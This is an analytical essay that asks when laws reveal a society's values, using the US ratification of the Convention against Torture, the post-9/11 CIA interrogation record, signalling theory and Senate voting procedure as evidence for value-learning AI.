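# When a law shows what a society values: supermajorities, deliberation, durability and enforcement, tested on the post-9/11 torture record

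## The torture ban, the interrogation program and the problem of reading values from them

A country's laws are evidence of what its people value, but some laws are much better evidence than others. A law may express a view that a society has thought through and means to keep, or it may be a gesture that required no sacrifice from the lawmakers who passed it. Historians and political scientists have long faced the problem of telling these apart, and it is now a practical problem for people who design AI systems to act on human values. The United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a good test case because its laws, opinion polls and government conduct conflicted on the torture of prisoners.

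In 2003 the United States was a party to the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) ("the Convention"), which prohibits torture in all circumstances. The torture statute, a chapter of the U.S. Code, also made torture outside the country a federal crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, or by death or life imprisonment if the victim dies. Pollsters found Americans split over torturing suspected terrorists. Meanwhile, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was holding suspects in secret prisons overseas, where interrogators had used waterboarding, strapping a prisoner down and pouring water over his face to make him feel that he was drowning.

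The extent of that program is still coming out. The CIA has acknowledged waterboarding three men. Political Wire's *CIA Waterboarded More Detainees Than It Admitted* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report of 25 November 2026 that the true number appears to be higher. The evidence is in FBI records released after the newspaper sued, according to Hindustan Times' *CIA waterboarded more 9/11 terror suspects than it admitted* (2026). In one record, a former CIA contractor who worked as a translator at a prison near Kabul told an FBI agent in 2012 of seeing a man on a board with its head end tilted down into water. Democracy Now!'s *Ex-Contractor's Testimony Suggests CIA Tortured More Prisoners Than It Admitted* (2026) describes that account and adds that nobody has ever faced criminal charges for the torture.

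An observer judging American values in 2003 by the statutes alone would conclude that Americans rejected torture without exception. The polls alone would suggest a divided country. The secret prisons alone would suggest that the government, at least, accepted torture when it judged the stakes high enough. The evidence conflicts partly because it comes from different people. Senators voted on the treaty in 1990, members of the public answered survey questions more than a decade later, and a fairly small number of officials ran the prisons without telling either group.

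Value inference means working out what a person or society values from evidence such as laws, statements, polls and conduct. A value-learning system is an AI system that infers human values from evidence rather than relying only on a fixed list of goals. Some researchers have proposed that such a system should learn partly from law. The relevant laws here are codified norms, which are rules of conduct written into a constitution, treaty or statute.

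A law's text is weak evidence of how seriously anyone meant it, since a sincere legislature and an insincere one can pass the same words. Observers can also look at procedural markers, which are features of how lawmakers made or kept a law that serve as evidence of the values behind it. Four of them recur in arguments about the torture ban. Supermajority approval means that the law needed and won the votes of well over half the legislators, which usually takes support from more than one party. A record of deliberation consists of the hearings, committee reports and debates in which lawmakers weighed reasons and objections before they voted. Survival across changes of government means that the law stayed in force after people who had not made it gained the power to repeal or abandon it. Enforcement machinery consists of the penalties, prosecutors, courts and monitoring bodies that can impose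 consequences for breaking the law.

### What the ban says

Article 1 of the Convention defines torture as intentionally causing someone severe physical or mental pain or suffering for certain kinds of purpose. The examples it gives are getting information or a confession from the victim or someone else, punishment, intimidation, coercion, and any reason based on discrimination. A public official or someone acting in an official capacity must inflict the pain, instigate it, consent to it or acquiesce in it. The definition excludes pain that comes only from lawful punishment.

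A CIA interrogation of a terrorism suspect easily meets most of these conditions, because the interrogator works for the state and obtaining information is the first purpose on the list. A lawyer could seriously contest only severity and intent, and a Justice Department memo of August 2002 contested both.

Under Article 2(2), "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" may justify torture, including war, the threat of war, internal political instability and any other public emergency. Article 2(3) rules out the excuse of superior orders. *U.N. Convention Against Torture (CAT)* (2010), a Congressional Research Service briefing, quotes the State Department's 1988 explanation to the Senate that the drafters thought a rule without exceptions was necessary because governments commonly invoke emergencies to justify limiting basic rights. The drafters therefore had situations like the autumn of 2001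 in mind. A government that breaks the ban in a crisis cannot plausibly say that nobody meant it to apply in one, as it could with the many laws that don't mention emergencies.

Article 16 covers "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment" that does not amount to torture. The Convention does not define this lesser category and imposes lighter duties for it. Article 4 requires a state to make every act of torture a crime. A state must also prevent lesser ill-treatment in territory under its jurisdiction, but the Convention does not expressly require it to make such treatment a crime, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Article 16 also applies the rules on training, review of interrogation methods, investigation and victims' complaints to this category. It does not mention the no-exceptions rule of Article 2(2). The United States narrowed the category further when it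 joined, by accepting Article 16 only as far as the US Constitution already prohibited such treatment.

Much therefore depends on whether a method counts as torture. In its 1988 analysis, the State Department set a high threshold. Its examples of torture were sustained systematic beating, applying electric current to sensitive parts of the body, and hanging people in positions of extreme pain. It described police brutality as deplorable but generally short of torture. Because the treaty allowed no exceptions, an official who wanted to use harsh methods after 2001 had much more to gain by arguing that they weren't torture than by asking for an exception. This makes it harder to infer values from the ban, because two people can both sincerely accept an absolute ban on torture and still disagree about whether a given prisoner was tortured.

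### How the treaty became binding

Only the President can ratify a treaty, although people often say that the Senate ratified the Convention. In an interview on the Senate's website, Arthur Rynearson describes the Senate's consent as necessary but not sufficient, because the President cannot ratify without it and can still decline to ratify after getting it. A treaty like the Convention becomes binding in roughly four steps.

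The executive branch negotiates and signs a treaty before the Senate votes on it. The United States signed the Convention on 18 April 1988, and a month later President Ronald Reagan sent it to the Senate. In his message, he wrote that ratification would "clearly express United States opposition to torture" (Reagan Library, 1988). He was, in effect, telling the Senate that its vote should count as evidence of what the country valued. He also wrote that he intended to refuse the treaty's monitoring committee the power to investigate systematic torture in the United States. That refusal does not appear in the final American conditions in *Reservations and Declarations*.

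The Senate then considers the treaty, following the procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). The treaty goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can report it to the full Senate or not act on it, in which case it can stay there from one Congress to the next. If it reaches the floor, senators vote on a "resolution of ratification", to which they may add conditions by a simple majority. The final vote needs two-thirds of the senators present and voting. The Senate gave its consent to the Convention on 27 October 1990.

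For many treaties Congress also has to pass a law, because US courts can apply a treaty provision directly, as they would a statute, only if it is self-executing (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). Other provisions bind the country in its dealings with other states but create no rights or duties that a US court will enforce. The Senate declared that Articles 1 to 16 of the Convention were not self-executing. A prosecutor therefore could not charge anyone under the Convention itself, and Congress had to create a crime. Congress assumed that existing laws on assault, manslaughter and murder already covered torture at home, so the torture statute, enacted on 30 April 1994, covers only torture abroad.

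The final step is to deposit the ratification document. The President ratifies a treaty by signing this document, and if the treaty has many parties, the government deposits it with an official keeper, here the Secretary-General of the United Nations. David Stewart, a State Department lawyer who had worked on getting the Senate's consent, wrote in *The Torture Convention and The Reception of International Criminal Law* (1991) that the United States would hold its document back until the implementing law had passed. The United States deposited it on 21 October 1994, and the Convention took effect for the country on 20 November. The torture statute took effect the same day, because Congress had written it to start only once the country was a party.

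The whole process took six and a half years from signature, which was quick by American standards. The Senate received the Genocide Convention in 1949 and did not consent to it until 1986. Stewart also counted five human rights treaties from the Carter administration (1977 to 1981) that were still waiting in the Senate as he wrote. The government completed all four steps for the torture treaty, though it could have let the treaty stall at any of them without openly rejecting it. Joining was not unusual internationally, however. The United Nations now lists 176 parties to the Convention against Torture.

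### Chronology, 1984 to 2026

Congress formally opposed torture before the UN adopted a final text. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* notes that both Houses unanimously supported the draft in a 1984 joint resolution, which reaffirmed opposition to torture as a continuing policy of the U.S. government. The 2025 entry below comes from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Prosecution of Overseas Torture* (2025).

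| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 October 1984 | Reagan signs the joint resolution supporting the draft Convention |
| 10 December 1984 | The UN General Assembly adopts the Convention |
| 18 April 1988 | The United States signs |
| 27 October 1990 | The Senate gives its consent, with conditions |
| 30 April 1994 | The torture statute becomes law |
| 21 October 1994 | The United States deposits its ratification |
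| 11 September 2001 | Al-Qaeda attacks New York and Washington |
| 26 October 2001 | Congress adds conspiracy to the torture statute |
| 1 August 2002 | A Justice Department memo reads the statute narrowly |
| 28 October 2004 | Congress extends the statute to US bases and buildings abroad |
| December 2005 | The Detainee Treatment Act bans cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in US custody |
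| 22 January 2009 | President Barack Obama tells interrogators not to rely on the Justice Department's legal opinions of 2001 to 2009 |
| 15 April 2025 | The Justice Department announces the conviction of Michael Sang Correa under the torture statute, for torture in The Gambia |
| 25 November 2026 | The *New York Times* reports that the CIA appears to have waterboarded more than three men |

The 2004 entry qualifies the description of American law in 2003. Until it was amended in 2004, the torture statute treated US bases and buildings abroad as part of the United States when an American was the offender or the victim. The statute covered only torture "outside the United States", so the Congressional Research Service concluded that it did not appear to apply in those places. Other federal criminal laws, such as those against assault and maiming, did apply there.

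### Two readings of the record

There are two main ways to fit the law and the program together.

On the changed-values reading, Americans opposed torture without exception when they joined the Convention in 1994, but enough of them stopped after the attacks that the treaty was a poor guide to what the country valued in 2003. The wording stayed the same only because withdrawing from a torture treaty is slow and embarrassing, and a government that wants to torture can find easier ways around it.

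On the unenforced-values reading, Americans continued to reject torture. A group of officials secretly breached the treaty's ban, and the people responsible for stopping or punishing them did neither. The program is therefore no better evidence of American values than tax fraud is of whether a country believes in taxation. The treaty was still a good guide to those values in 2003.

A value-learning system advising an American official in 2003 would have had to treat the Convention either as out of date or as the standard for judging the program, and its advice would have depended on which it chose.

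The two readings also imply different behavior. If values had changed, politicians would probably have argued openly for an exception and legislators would have tried to write one into law. If the old values had survived but gone unenforced, officials would more likely have acted in secret, continued to condemn torture in public, and relied on legal opinions that kept the ban but narrowed the meaning of "torture". The chronology appears to favor the second reading. Congress widened the torture statute twice after the attacks and passed a further ban in 2005. The Congressional Research Service records that President George W. Bush, whose administration ran the program, described freedom from torture as "an inalienable human right" in 2003 and 2004.

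But these facts are weaker evidence than they seem. The October 2001 amendment was one of several conspiracy provisions in the USA PATRIOT Act, a long antiterrorism law, and may show nothing about legislators' views on interrogation. A government that has already decided its own methods are not torture can easily condemn torture. Secrecy is ambiguous too, because intelligence agencies hide lawful operations as well as unlawful ones. Each reading may also be right about different people. For instance, much of the public may have changed its mind while most of the Senate did not.

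Both readings assume that the ban expressed a real value when the United States adopted it. If the Senate's 1990 vote was a gesture, there was no firm commitment for the attacks to change or for officials to leave unenforced, and the program shows only that the United States could easily break a promise it had made without much sacrifice.

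## Cheap talk, costly signals and considered judgment

Whether the Senate's 1990 vote was a gesture depends partly on what senators who didn't mean it stood to lose by voting as they did. Economists have studied such problems since the 1970s. In their models, a sender knows something that a receiver wants to know, and the receiver has to decide how much to believe. With a law, the senders are the lawmakers, and the receiver is anyone who later tries to work out what they or their country valued.

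### When a free message carries information

Cheap talk is a statement that someone can make without giving anything up and without being punished if it is false. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the example of a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco thinks the two are equally likely and must give her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. In the table, the first number in each cell is Sally's benefit and the second is Rayco's.

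| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sally's ability is low | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

Rayco wants to give Sally a job that matches her ability, but Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better. If Rayco believed whatever she said, a low-ability Sally would claim high ability and get a payoff of 2 instead of 1. Both kinds of Sally would therefore make the same claim, and Rayco learns nothing from it. It still thinks high and low ability equally likely, so it gives even a truthful, high-ability Sally the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to Rayco on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one.

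Suppose instead that a low-ability Sally would be miserable in the demanding job and would get 0 from it, not 2, with the other payoffs unchanged. She would then have no reason to lie. Talking is still free, but Rayco can believe her because she and Rayco now want the same thing.

Most real cases fall in between. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a sender who wants the receiver to be somewhat wrong, but not wildly wrong. It shows that the sender can still reveal which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose Sally's ability is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and she wants Rayco to overestimate it by 0.1. An exact figure would be useless, because she would always inflate it. But "low" and "high" can work if the gap between them is so big that saying "high" when her ability is low would make Rayco overestimate it by much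 more than she wants.

The dividing line, *a*, has to fall where Sally is indifferent between the two words. Rayco takes "low" to mean the middle of the lower range, *a*/2, and "high" to mean the middle of the upper range, (1 + *a*)/2. If Sally minds errors in either direction equally, she is indifferent when the belief she wants, *a* + 0.1, is halfway between those two numbers, which gives *a* = 0.3. If she wanted Rayco to overestimate by 0.25 or more, the line would drop to zero and her words would carry no information.

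Politicians talking about torture are often in the same position as the Sally who wants the better-paid job. In 1984 a member of Congress who detested torture and one who had never thought about it could both look good by supporting the joint resolution against it, without giving anything up. The vote was unanimous, as we would expect whether or not the members were sincere.

Cheap talk still deserves some weight, though. Farrell and Rabin point out that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. They also note that in any cheap-talk game, the receiver can ignore everything the sender says, so the sender might as well babble. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, but Farrell and Rabin think it absurd to expect this outcome when people share a language and have no reason to deceive each other.

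### Paying to be believed

A costly signal is an act that gives an observer information because an insincere actor would not have found it worth the cost. The standard account is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In its numerical example, employers cannot see how productive applicants are. Workers in Group I are worth 1 to an employer and workers in Group II are worth 2. Education does not affect productivity, but an amount *y* of it costs a Group I worker *y* in money and effort, and a Group II worker only *y*/2.

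Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A Group I worker who got the education would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without it. A Group II worker would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than the 1 available without it. Only Group II workers get the education, so the employers' assumption is correct. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would sort the workers equally well.

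The sorting depends on education costing one group less than the other. If it cost everyone the same, however much that was, both groups would make the same choice and employers could not tell them apart. Spence also observes that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, since the people who acquire it easily may have one ability and lack another. Similarly, knowing that a law was hard to make doesn't help an observer much without knowing which kinds of lawmaker would have found it easier.

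*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a government to show that it means what it says, which differ in when the government bears the cost. It can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands, for example by making a threat in public, so that its own citizens will punish it if it backs down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

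That result is probably too optimistic. Fearon noted that the model's logic for ruling out bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, reports a later finding that bluffing can return once the model accounts for how mobilizing troops also improves the chance of winning. Experiments by Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, also found that a small sunk cost or a small penalty for backing down made a signal no more credible than a free one, though large costs did make signals more credible.

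The United States incurred both kinds of cost for the Convention. Over several years, officials and senators spent time on it that they could not recover. But that was a small cost for a government of that size, and the prosecutions, lawsuits and embarrassment abroad it would face if it later tortured were more important. The size of these later costs depends on how likely someone is to impose them.

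Martin applies the same reasoning to countries joining international institutions. In Martin's model, countries can't tell which of the others are reliable. If joining costs very little, unreliable countries join too, and then cheat. A moderate cost deters only the unreliable ones, and a very high cost deters everybody. The Convention's parties include many countries with bad records on torture, which suggests that joining it costs little. We can therefore learn little about a country from its membership alone.

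### Two conditions for learning from a legislator

McNollgast is the joint pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, who study political institutions. Their *Legislative Intent* (1994) asks when a judge can learn anything from what legislators said and did while making a law. It gives two conditions, either of which is enough.

- **Cost.** The sender bore some cost to send the signal. The content may be meaningless, but the observer at least learns that the sender expected the benefit to be greater than the cost.
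- **Punishment.** Someone can punish the sender for a false signal. Some lies then don't pay, namely those for which the expected benefit is smaller than the expected penalty, and the observer can rule these out.

Much of what legislators say meets neither condition. McNollgast repeat the example of a House member whose statement in the official record of debate admitted that the member was not really speaking but was back in the office, typing. By contrast, other members rely on the floor manager, who steers a bill through debate, to explain what the bill means, and a manager who misleads them can lose their trust and later appointments. McNollgast use the two conditions to decide which legislative documents are worth reading.

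Legislators can lie, and they are sometimes punished for it. The punishment condition covers this case, which theorists have often left out. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theoretical work assumes either that senders can lie freely or that they can withhold information but cannot lie.

The cost condition shows that the sender wanted something, but not what it was. The punishment condition rules out only the lies that the penalty makes unprofitable, so a sender may still lie if they expect to escape the penalty or stand to gain a great deal.

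### Measuring how much a signal shows

The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

In an example from McNollgast, a judge thinks an unclear clause could have any of four meanings, and gives A a probability of 0.4 and B, C and D 0.2 each. The floor manager then says that the clause means D, and in the judge's experience floor managers are right nine times out of ten. The manager's statement therefore has a probability of 0.9 if D is correct and 0.1 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

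The judge updates by multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio. The odds on D were 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. The probability of meaning A, previously the most likely, falls to about 0.15.

The result is sensitive to the 0.1. A manager who gets it wrong could presumably name any of the three wrong meanings. If each is equally likely, the chance of wrongly naming D is only about 0.033, the ratio becomes 27, and the probability of D rises to about 0.87. People judging evidence tend to ask how well it fits their own hypothesis and forget to ask how often they would see the same evidence if that hypothesis were false.

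Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Senate that truly rejected torture would have approved the Convention with probability 0.9, and that a Senate that only wanted credit for opposing torture would have approved it with probability 0.75. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.2, so an observer who started out thinking the two kinds of Senate equally likely should raise the probability that the Senate truly rejected torture only from 50 percent to about 55 percent. When Sally wanted the demanding job regardless of her ability, the ratio for her claim was exactly 1. In Spence's example, the ratio for education has no upper limit, because no Group I worker ever gets it.

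### Signing a treaty in order to break it

A likelihood ratio can also be below 1, which means the evidence counts against the hypothesis it appears to support. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) argue in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* that dictators' signatures on the Convention are evidence of this kind.

They start by noting that 74 of the 129 authoritarian regimes in their sample for 1985 to 1996 never signed, although all of them should have if signing had no drawbacks for a dictator. Statistical studies have also found that dictatorships that torture more are more likely to sign, which is puzzling if dictators sign because they intend to comply.

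The model has two players, a ruler and a domestic opposition. The opposition values being in power at *C*, a number greater than 1. The ruler values it at *C* + *R*, where *R* is between 0 and 1 and only the ruler knows *R*.

1. The ruler signs the Convention or doesn't.
2. The ruler chooses an amount of repression, *t*, while the opposition chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into removing him. Each unit costs the player who chooses it 1.
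3. The ruler survives with probability *t*/(*t* + *e*).
4. A ruler who signed and then loses power pays a penalty, *P*. A ruler who didn't sign pays nothing extra.

The penalty represents the risk of arrest and trial after leaving office. A ruler still in office faces little such risk. The Convention requires its members to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers they find on their territory. Hollyer and Rosendorff cite the case of Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile. In 1998 the British Law Lords considered whether Britain could extradite him to Spain. They held that he could be extradited only for offenses after 1988, when Britain ratified the Convention.

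A simple example shows why a ruler would want to look determined. Suppose *C* is 2, nobody signs anything, and the opposition can see *R*. If *R* is 0, both sides exert 0.5 units of effort and the ruler has an even chance of surviving. If *R* is 1, the ruler represses more (0.72), the opposition tries slightly less hard (0.48) because its effort now achieves less, and the ruler's chance rises to 60 percent. Every ruler would therefore like the opposition to believe that *R* is high, but claiming to be ruthless is cheap talk.

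A ruler who signs and then falls from power suffers the penalty *P*, so the expected penalty is smaller for a ruler who is less likely to fall. With a *P* of 1 and the survival chances just given, it is 0.5 for the ruler with an *R* of 0 and 0.4 for the ruler with an *R* of 1, before either side adjusts to the signature. This is Spence's condition again, with determination to hold on to power in place of productivity. When a known torturer accepts a penalty that he will face only if he loses power, the opposition concludes that he is determined to keep it.

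If the penalty is low enough, every ruler signs and the opposition learns nothing, and if it is high enough, nobody signs. In the middle range, only the rulers who value office most sign, and they are also the ones who will torture most to keep it. Signatories survive longer in the model because they were more determined to begin with, their opponents try less hard, and the penalty gives them another reason not to give up power. In *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?*, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) cite Idriss Déby of Chad as an example of a repressive signatory. Déby faced repeated coup attempts between 1990 and 1995, responded with large-scale torture, and signed the Convention in 1995.

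The explanation is ingenious, but the political scientist James Vreeland has proposed another. Where a dictator tolerates opposition parties, he argues, activists more often overstep the limits and are tortured for it, and the same parties press the government to sign treaties. Hollyer and Rosendorff reply that this doesn't explain why an opposition would demand a treaty that fails to restrain the government. A more basic doubt about their own explanation is whether people living under a dictator need a treaty signature to learn how ruthless he is. They answer that opposition movements often misjudge their chances. This shows that opponents are uncertain, but not that they pay attention to treaties.

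A dictator's signature may reflect his determination to stay in power or pressure from opposition parties. Either way, it isn't good evidence that he rejects torture, so which side is right matters little for inferring values.

The model does not apply directly to the United States. It assumes that more repression helps a government stay in office, and the paper limits it to autocracies on the grounds that this doesn't hold in democracies. Ronald Reagan was not trying to frighten his domestic opponents when he sent the Convention to the Senate. An observer who counted all signatures alike would therefore be mixing two groups of countries in which signing can mean opposite things. The opposition in the model does learn something true from the costly signature, but it learns how firmly the ruler holds power. It would be badly wrong to take the signature as a promise to stop torturing.

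### Bills that nobody expects to pass

Democracies have a version of this problem too. In every Congress from 2011 to 2020, Representative Rob Woodall of Georgia introduced a bill to abolish the federal income tax and the agency that collects it, and it never passed. Gibbs, Crosson and Cameron (2021), in *Message Legislation and the Politics of Virtue Signaling*, call such proposals message bills, meaning bills with no hope of passing that legislators write to show voters their own good qualities.

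Introducing these bills can show voters what a representative wants, even though voters know the bills will fail. In the model, a voter wants an existing policy repealed and has a representative who is either a zealot, who wants the same thing, or a slacker, who doesn't care. Suppose that being taken for a zealot improves the representative's chance of reelection, that this improvement is worth 5, and that each bill takes time and effort worth 2. A slacker would introduce two bills but not three, because three take time and effort worth 6. A zealot may introduce three anyway, because a zealot also cares about who will hold the seat if repeal becomes possible later, so a voter who sees three bills can tell that the representative is a zealot.

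Gibbs and colleagues tested the model on 1,007 bills from five Congresses, using estimates of where each bill and the existing policy stood on a left-right scale. Most of the bills had no realistic chance of passing. As the model predicted, members sponsored more of these hopeless bills on subjects that mattered to their districts' economies, as did members whose views were further from existing policy. The data did not support the prediction that members would sponsor more when their party looked likely to win control soon. The researchers counted every hopeless bill as a message bill, though some sponsors may have been preparing for a later attempt.

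Message bills meet McNollgast's cost condition, and voters may be right to believe them. But these bills show voters only how zealous one representative is, not what Congress as a whole wants, let alone the country. Unlike these bills, the Senate's vote on the Convention had legal effect. Still, a senator could have voted for the Convention with a similar motive, especially if the conditions attached to it made any change at home seem unlikely.

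### Credible and considered commitments

All of this theory is about whether a commitment is credible, which means that observers have good reason to expect its maker to keep it. To learn what a society values, we also need to know whether the commitment reflects a considered judgment, a view held after having time, information and exposure to the opposing arguments. People easily confuse the two properties because both make a commitment seem serious, but a commitment can have either one without the other.

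| | Considered | Not considered |
|---|---|---|
| **Credible** | Civil Rights Act of 1964 | USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 |
| **Not credible** | Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) | H.R. 6361, a 2018 bill to abolish the US immigration enforcement agency |

The Senate debated the Civil Rights Act for more than two months, and the bill's opponents used nearly every argument and delaying tactic they had. The law let the government sue segregated businesses and cut off federal money to institutions that discriminated.

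The PATRIOT Act also had real force, since it created crimes and gave investigators new powers that they used. But President Bush signed it 45 days after the September 11 attacks and only three days after its sponsors introduced the final bill. Congress set some of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, which suggests that members knew they were rushing.

Delegates from very different political and religious traditions argued over the Universal Declaration for nearly two years. Because it was a declaration and not a treaty, it did not legally bind the governments that voted for it, and it set up no court. H.R. 6361 was a message bill that died in committee. It may have been a credible sign of its sponsor's zeal, but it did not commit the United States to anything.

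The interrogation program is direct evidence about the torture ban's credibility, because officials broke the ban and nobody prosecuted them. It is much weaker evidence about whether Americans had thought the ban through. If Americans kept rejecting torture while officials evaded the law, the ban was considered but not very credible. If the Senate's vote was a gesture, the ban was neither considered nor credible. The secret prisons are compatible with both accounts, so an observer has to look at how lawmakers made and kept the law to decide between them. If lawmakers intended the ban as a precommitment, binding the country in advance against a choice they expected it to be tempted to make, it would need to be both considered and credible to work well.

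The four procedural markers are evidence of different things. Supermajority approval could show that a commitment is credible, since a government that breaks a promise backed by both parties may have to answer to both. But it is poor evidence that the commitment was carefully considered, because frightened people often agree with each other. The Senate passed the PATRIOT Act by 98 votes to 1.

A record of deliberation is mainly evidence of how carefully lawmakers considered a decision. Hearings and reports can show that lawmakers heard the case for allowing torture in an emergency and rejected it, but not that a later government will keep to that decision when an emergency comes.

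A law's survival across changes of government could show that it is credible, that the commitment behind it is considered, or both, depending on what the later governments did. If a government wanted to drop the law but found that the consequences would be too damaging, the law's survival shows that it is credible. If a government looked at the arguments again and kept the law, that adds to the evidence that the commitment is considered. But many old laws survive because nobody has thought about them for years, and their survival shows neither.

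Enforcement mechanisms affect a law's credibility, provided that officials use them. They can also be evidence of how serious the lawmakers were, because legislators who create a crime that their own government's agents might commit accept a risk they would avoid by only making a declaration. The size of that risk depends on whether they expected anyone to bring charges.

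## Supermajority approval

Treaties need the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if all 100 attend. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty that is approved has usually had substantial support in both. Such broad agreement among politicians may suggest that a treaty reflects what the country values, but it doesn't prove it.

### What 67 votes could show

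Agreement on this scale looks impressive because it would almost never happen by accident. Suppose that each of 100 senators decides without regard to the others and is as likely to vote yes as no. The chance of 67 or more yes votes is the number of ways to pick at least 67 senators out of 100, divided by all the ways the vote could go:

[C(100, 67) + C(100, 68) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00044

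If each of 100 senators independently has a 50 percent chance of voting yes, the chance of reaching 67 votes is about 4 in 10,000. If each has a 70 percent chance, it is about 78 percent. A successful vote is nearly 1,800 times as likely in the second case, so a single one would leave an observer almost certain that senators leaned toward yes.

This only works if the 100 senators judge independently. In 1990 the Senate had 55 Democrats and 45 Republicans. Suppose each party votes as its leaders instruct. Neither can reach 67 votes alone, so a treaty passes only when both parties' leaders support it. If each party's leaders independently have an even chance of supporting it, it passes a quarter of the time. In a crisis, all the senators may be reacting to the same event and the same frightened voters, so their votes may amount to a single judgment.

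| How senators vote | Chance of 67 if yes and no are equally likely | Chance of 67 if yes is 70% likely | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent senators | 0.00044 | 0.78 | About 1,800 |
| Two disciplined parties | 0.25 | 0.49 | About 2 |
| Everyone together | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Real senates fall somewhere between the top and bottom rows, but even a little dependence between votes greatly reduces the number of independent votes they are equivalent to. Statisticians estimate that number as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of votes cast and *r* is the average correlation between any two of them. For 100 votes, it is about nine when the correlation is only 0.1 and about two when it is 0.5.

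Vote trading causes a different problem, because a senator who trades supports one measure to win votes for another. Suppose 40 senators want treaty A, another 40 want treaty B, and each group mildly dislikes the other's treaty. Neither treaty can reach 67 votes on its merits. If the two groups trade votes, both treaties pass with at least 80, although only 40 senators wanted each one.

Even the ratio of 1,800 shows only that senators were inclined to vote yes, not whether they rejected torture or just wanted credit for opposing it.

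### The vote of 27 October 1990

No roll call shows how many U.S. senators voted for the Convention. The Senate's list of roll calls has three for 27 October 1990, the day it approved the Convention, and they were on the budget, affordable housing and the Clean Air Act. The Senate must therefore have approved the Convention by voice or by division, neither of which leaves a list of names.

Division is the more likely method, since the Senate has often used it for uncontested treaties. It approved a protocol on land mines that way in 1999, according to the U.S. Senate's *Treaties*, a log of committee and floor action. The Congressional Record (2002) shows the same procedure for two agreements to protect children. The presiding officer asked senators in favor to stand until counted, then asked opponents to do the same. The Record states that two-thirds of the senators present voted yes, but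 gives no total or names.

When a vote records no names, an observer loses several kinds of information, the most basic being the size of the majority. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators *present*, and a quorum is 51, so 34 votes could be enough. Democrats alone could have supplied that many in 1990, though the votes almost certainly came from both parties, because two Republican presidents had backed the treaty. Stewart describes how George H. W. Bush's administration revised Reagan's proposed conditions after critics objected to them. The Foreign Relations Committee, under the Democrat Claiborne Pell, had recommended approval in July, as the U.S. Senate's *Executive Calendar* (1990) records. But this evidence of support from both parties comes from the events around the vote, not from the vote itself.

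The missing names also rule out a very good test of the two readings of the post-9/11 record. Many senators of 1990 were still in office after the attacks and took positions on interrogation. With a roll call, a historian could check whether senators who voted for an absolute ban later changed their minds, which would favor the changed-values reading, or kept defending the ban, which would favor the other. Without a roll call, any change in the Senate's views could come from new senators replacing old ones.

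Voters also could not hold a senator to a vote that nobody had recorded. McNollgast's punishment condition is hard to meet when the sender is anonymous. A senator who voted for the Convention in 1990 and defended waterboarding in 2003 would not have had to explain the earlier vote.

The absence of a roll call is itself weak evidence. The Constitution lets one-fifth of the members present demand one, so at most a small minority can have wanted names on record. Perhaps nobody doubted the result. Time was also short, since the treaty was still on the Senate's calendar on 19 October and was approved on the last full day of the session, when senators had little time for roll calls they could avoid. Still, many passionate supporters might have wanted the credit, and determined opponents would have had good reason to force a recorded vote.

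### Ninety-nine votes for a tax treaty

Less than six weeks earlier, the Senate had approved a tax treaty with Spain by 99 votes to 0. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 101st Congress* (1990) lists every senator by name, so anyone can look up how Joe Biden, John McCain and Mitch McConnell voted on that treaty. No one can look up how they voted on torture, or whether they were in the room.

The treaty with Spain was meant to stop the two governments from taxing the same income and to make evasion harder. It mattered to companies doing business in Spain and hardly at all to anyone else. A senator had nothing to gain by opposing it, so the vote doesn't show that Americans felt more strongly about Spanish taxes.

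The Senate's arrangements for the vote make the indifference plain. Under an agreement printed in the Senate's calendar for 18 September, senators would take up eight tax treaties together at 2:15 p.m., debate them for ten minutes, and hold one vote that would count as seven. The vote on the Spanish treaty is officially timed at 2:26 p.m. Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 551*, an entry in a database of congressional votes, gives the same 99–0 result for another of the treaties, a European convention on sharing tax information. Someone counting unanimous treaty votes in the database would find seven that day, although senators voted on the treaties only once.

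A near-unanimous vote can concern something important. On 10 October, for example, the U.S. Senate voted 98 to 0 for the treaty that settled the international status of a reunified Germany. The tallies for Spain and Germany differ by one vote, so an observer cannot tell from the tallies alone which vote reflected a strong commitment. The observer also needs to know what was at stake and how much work senators put in.

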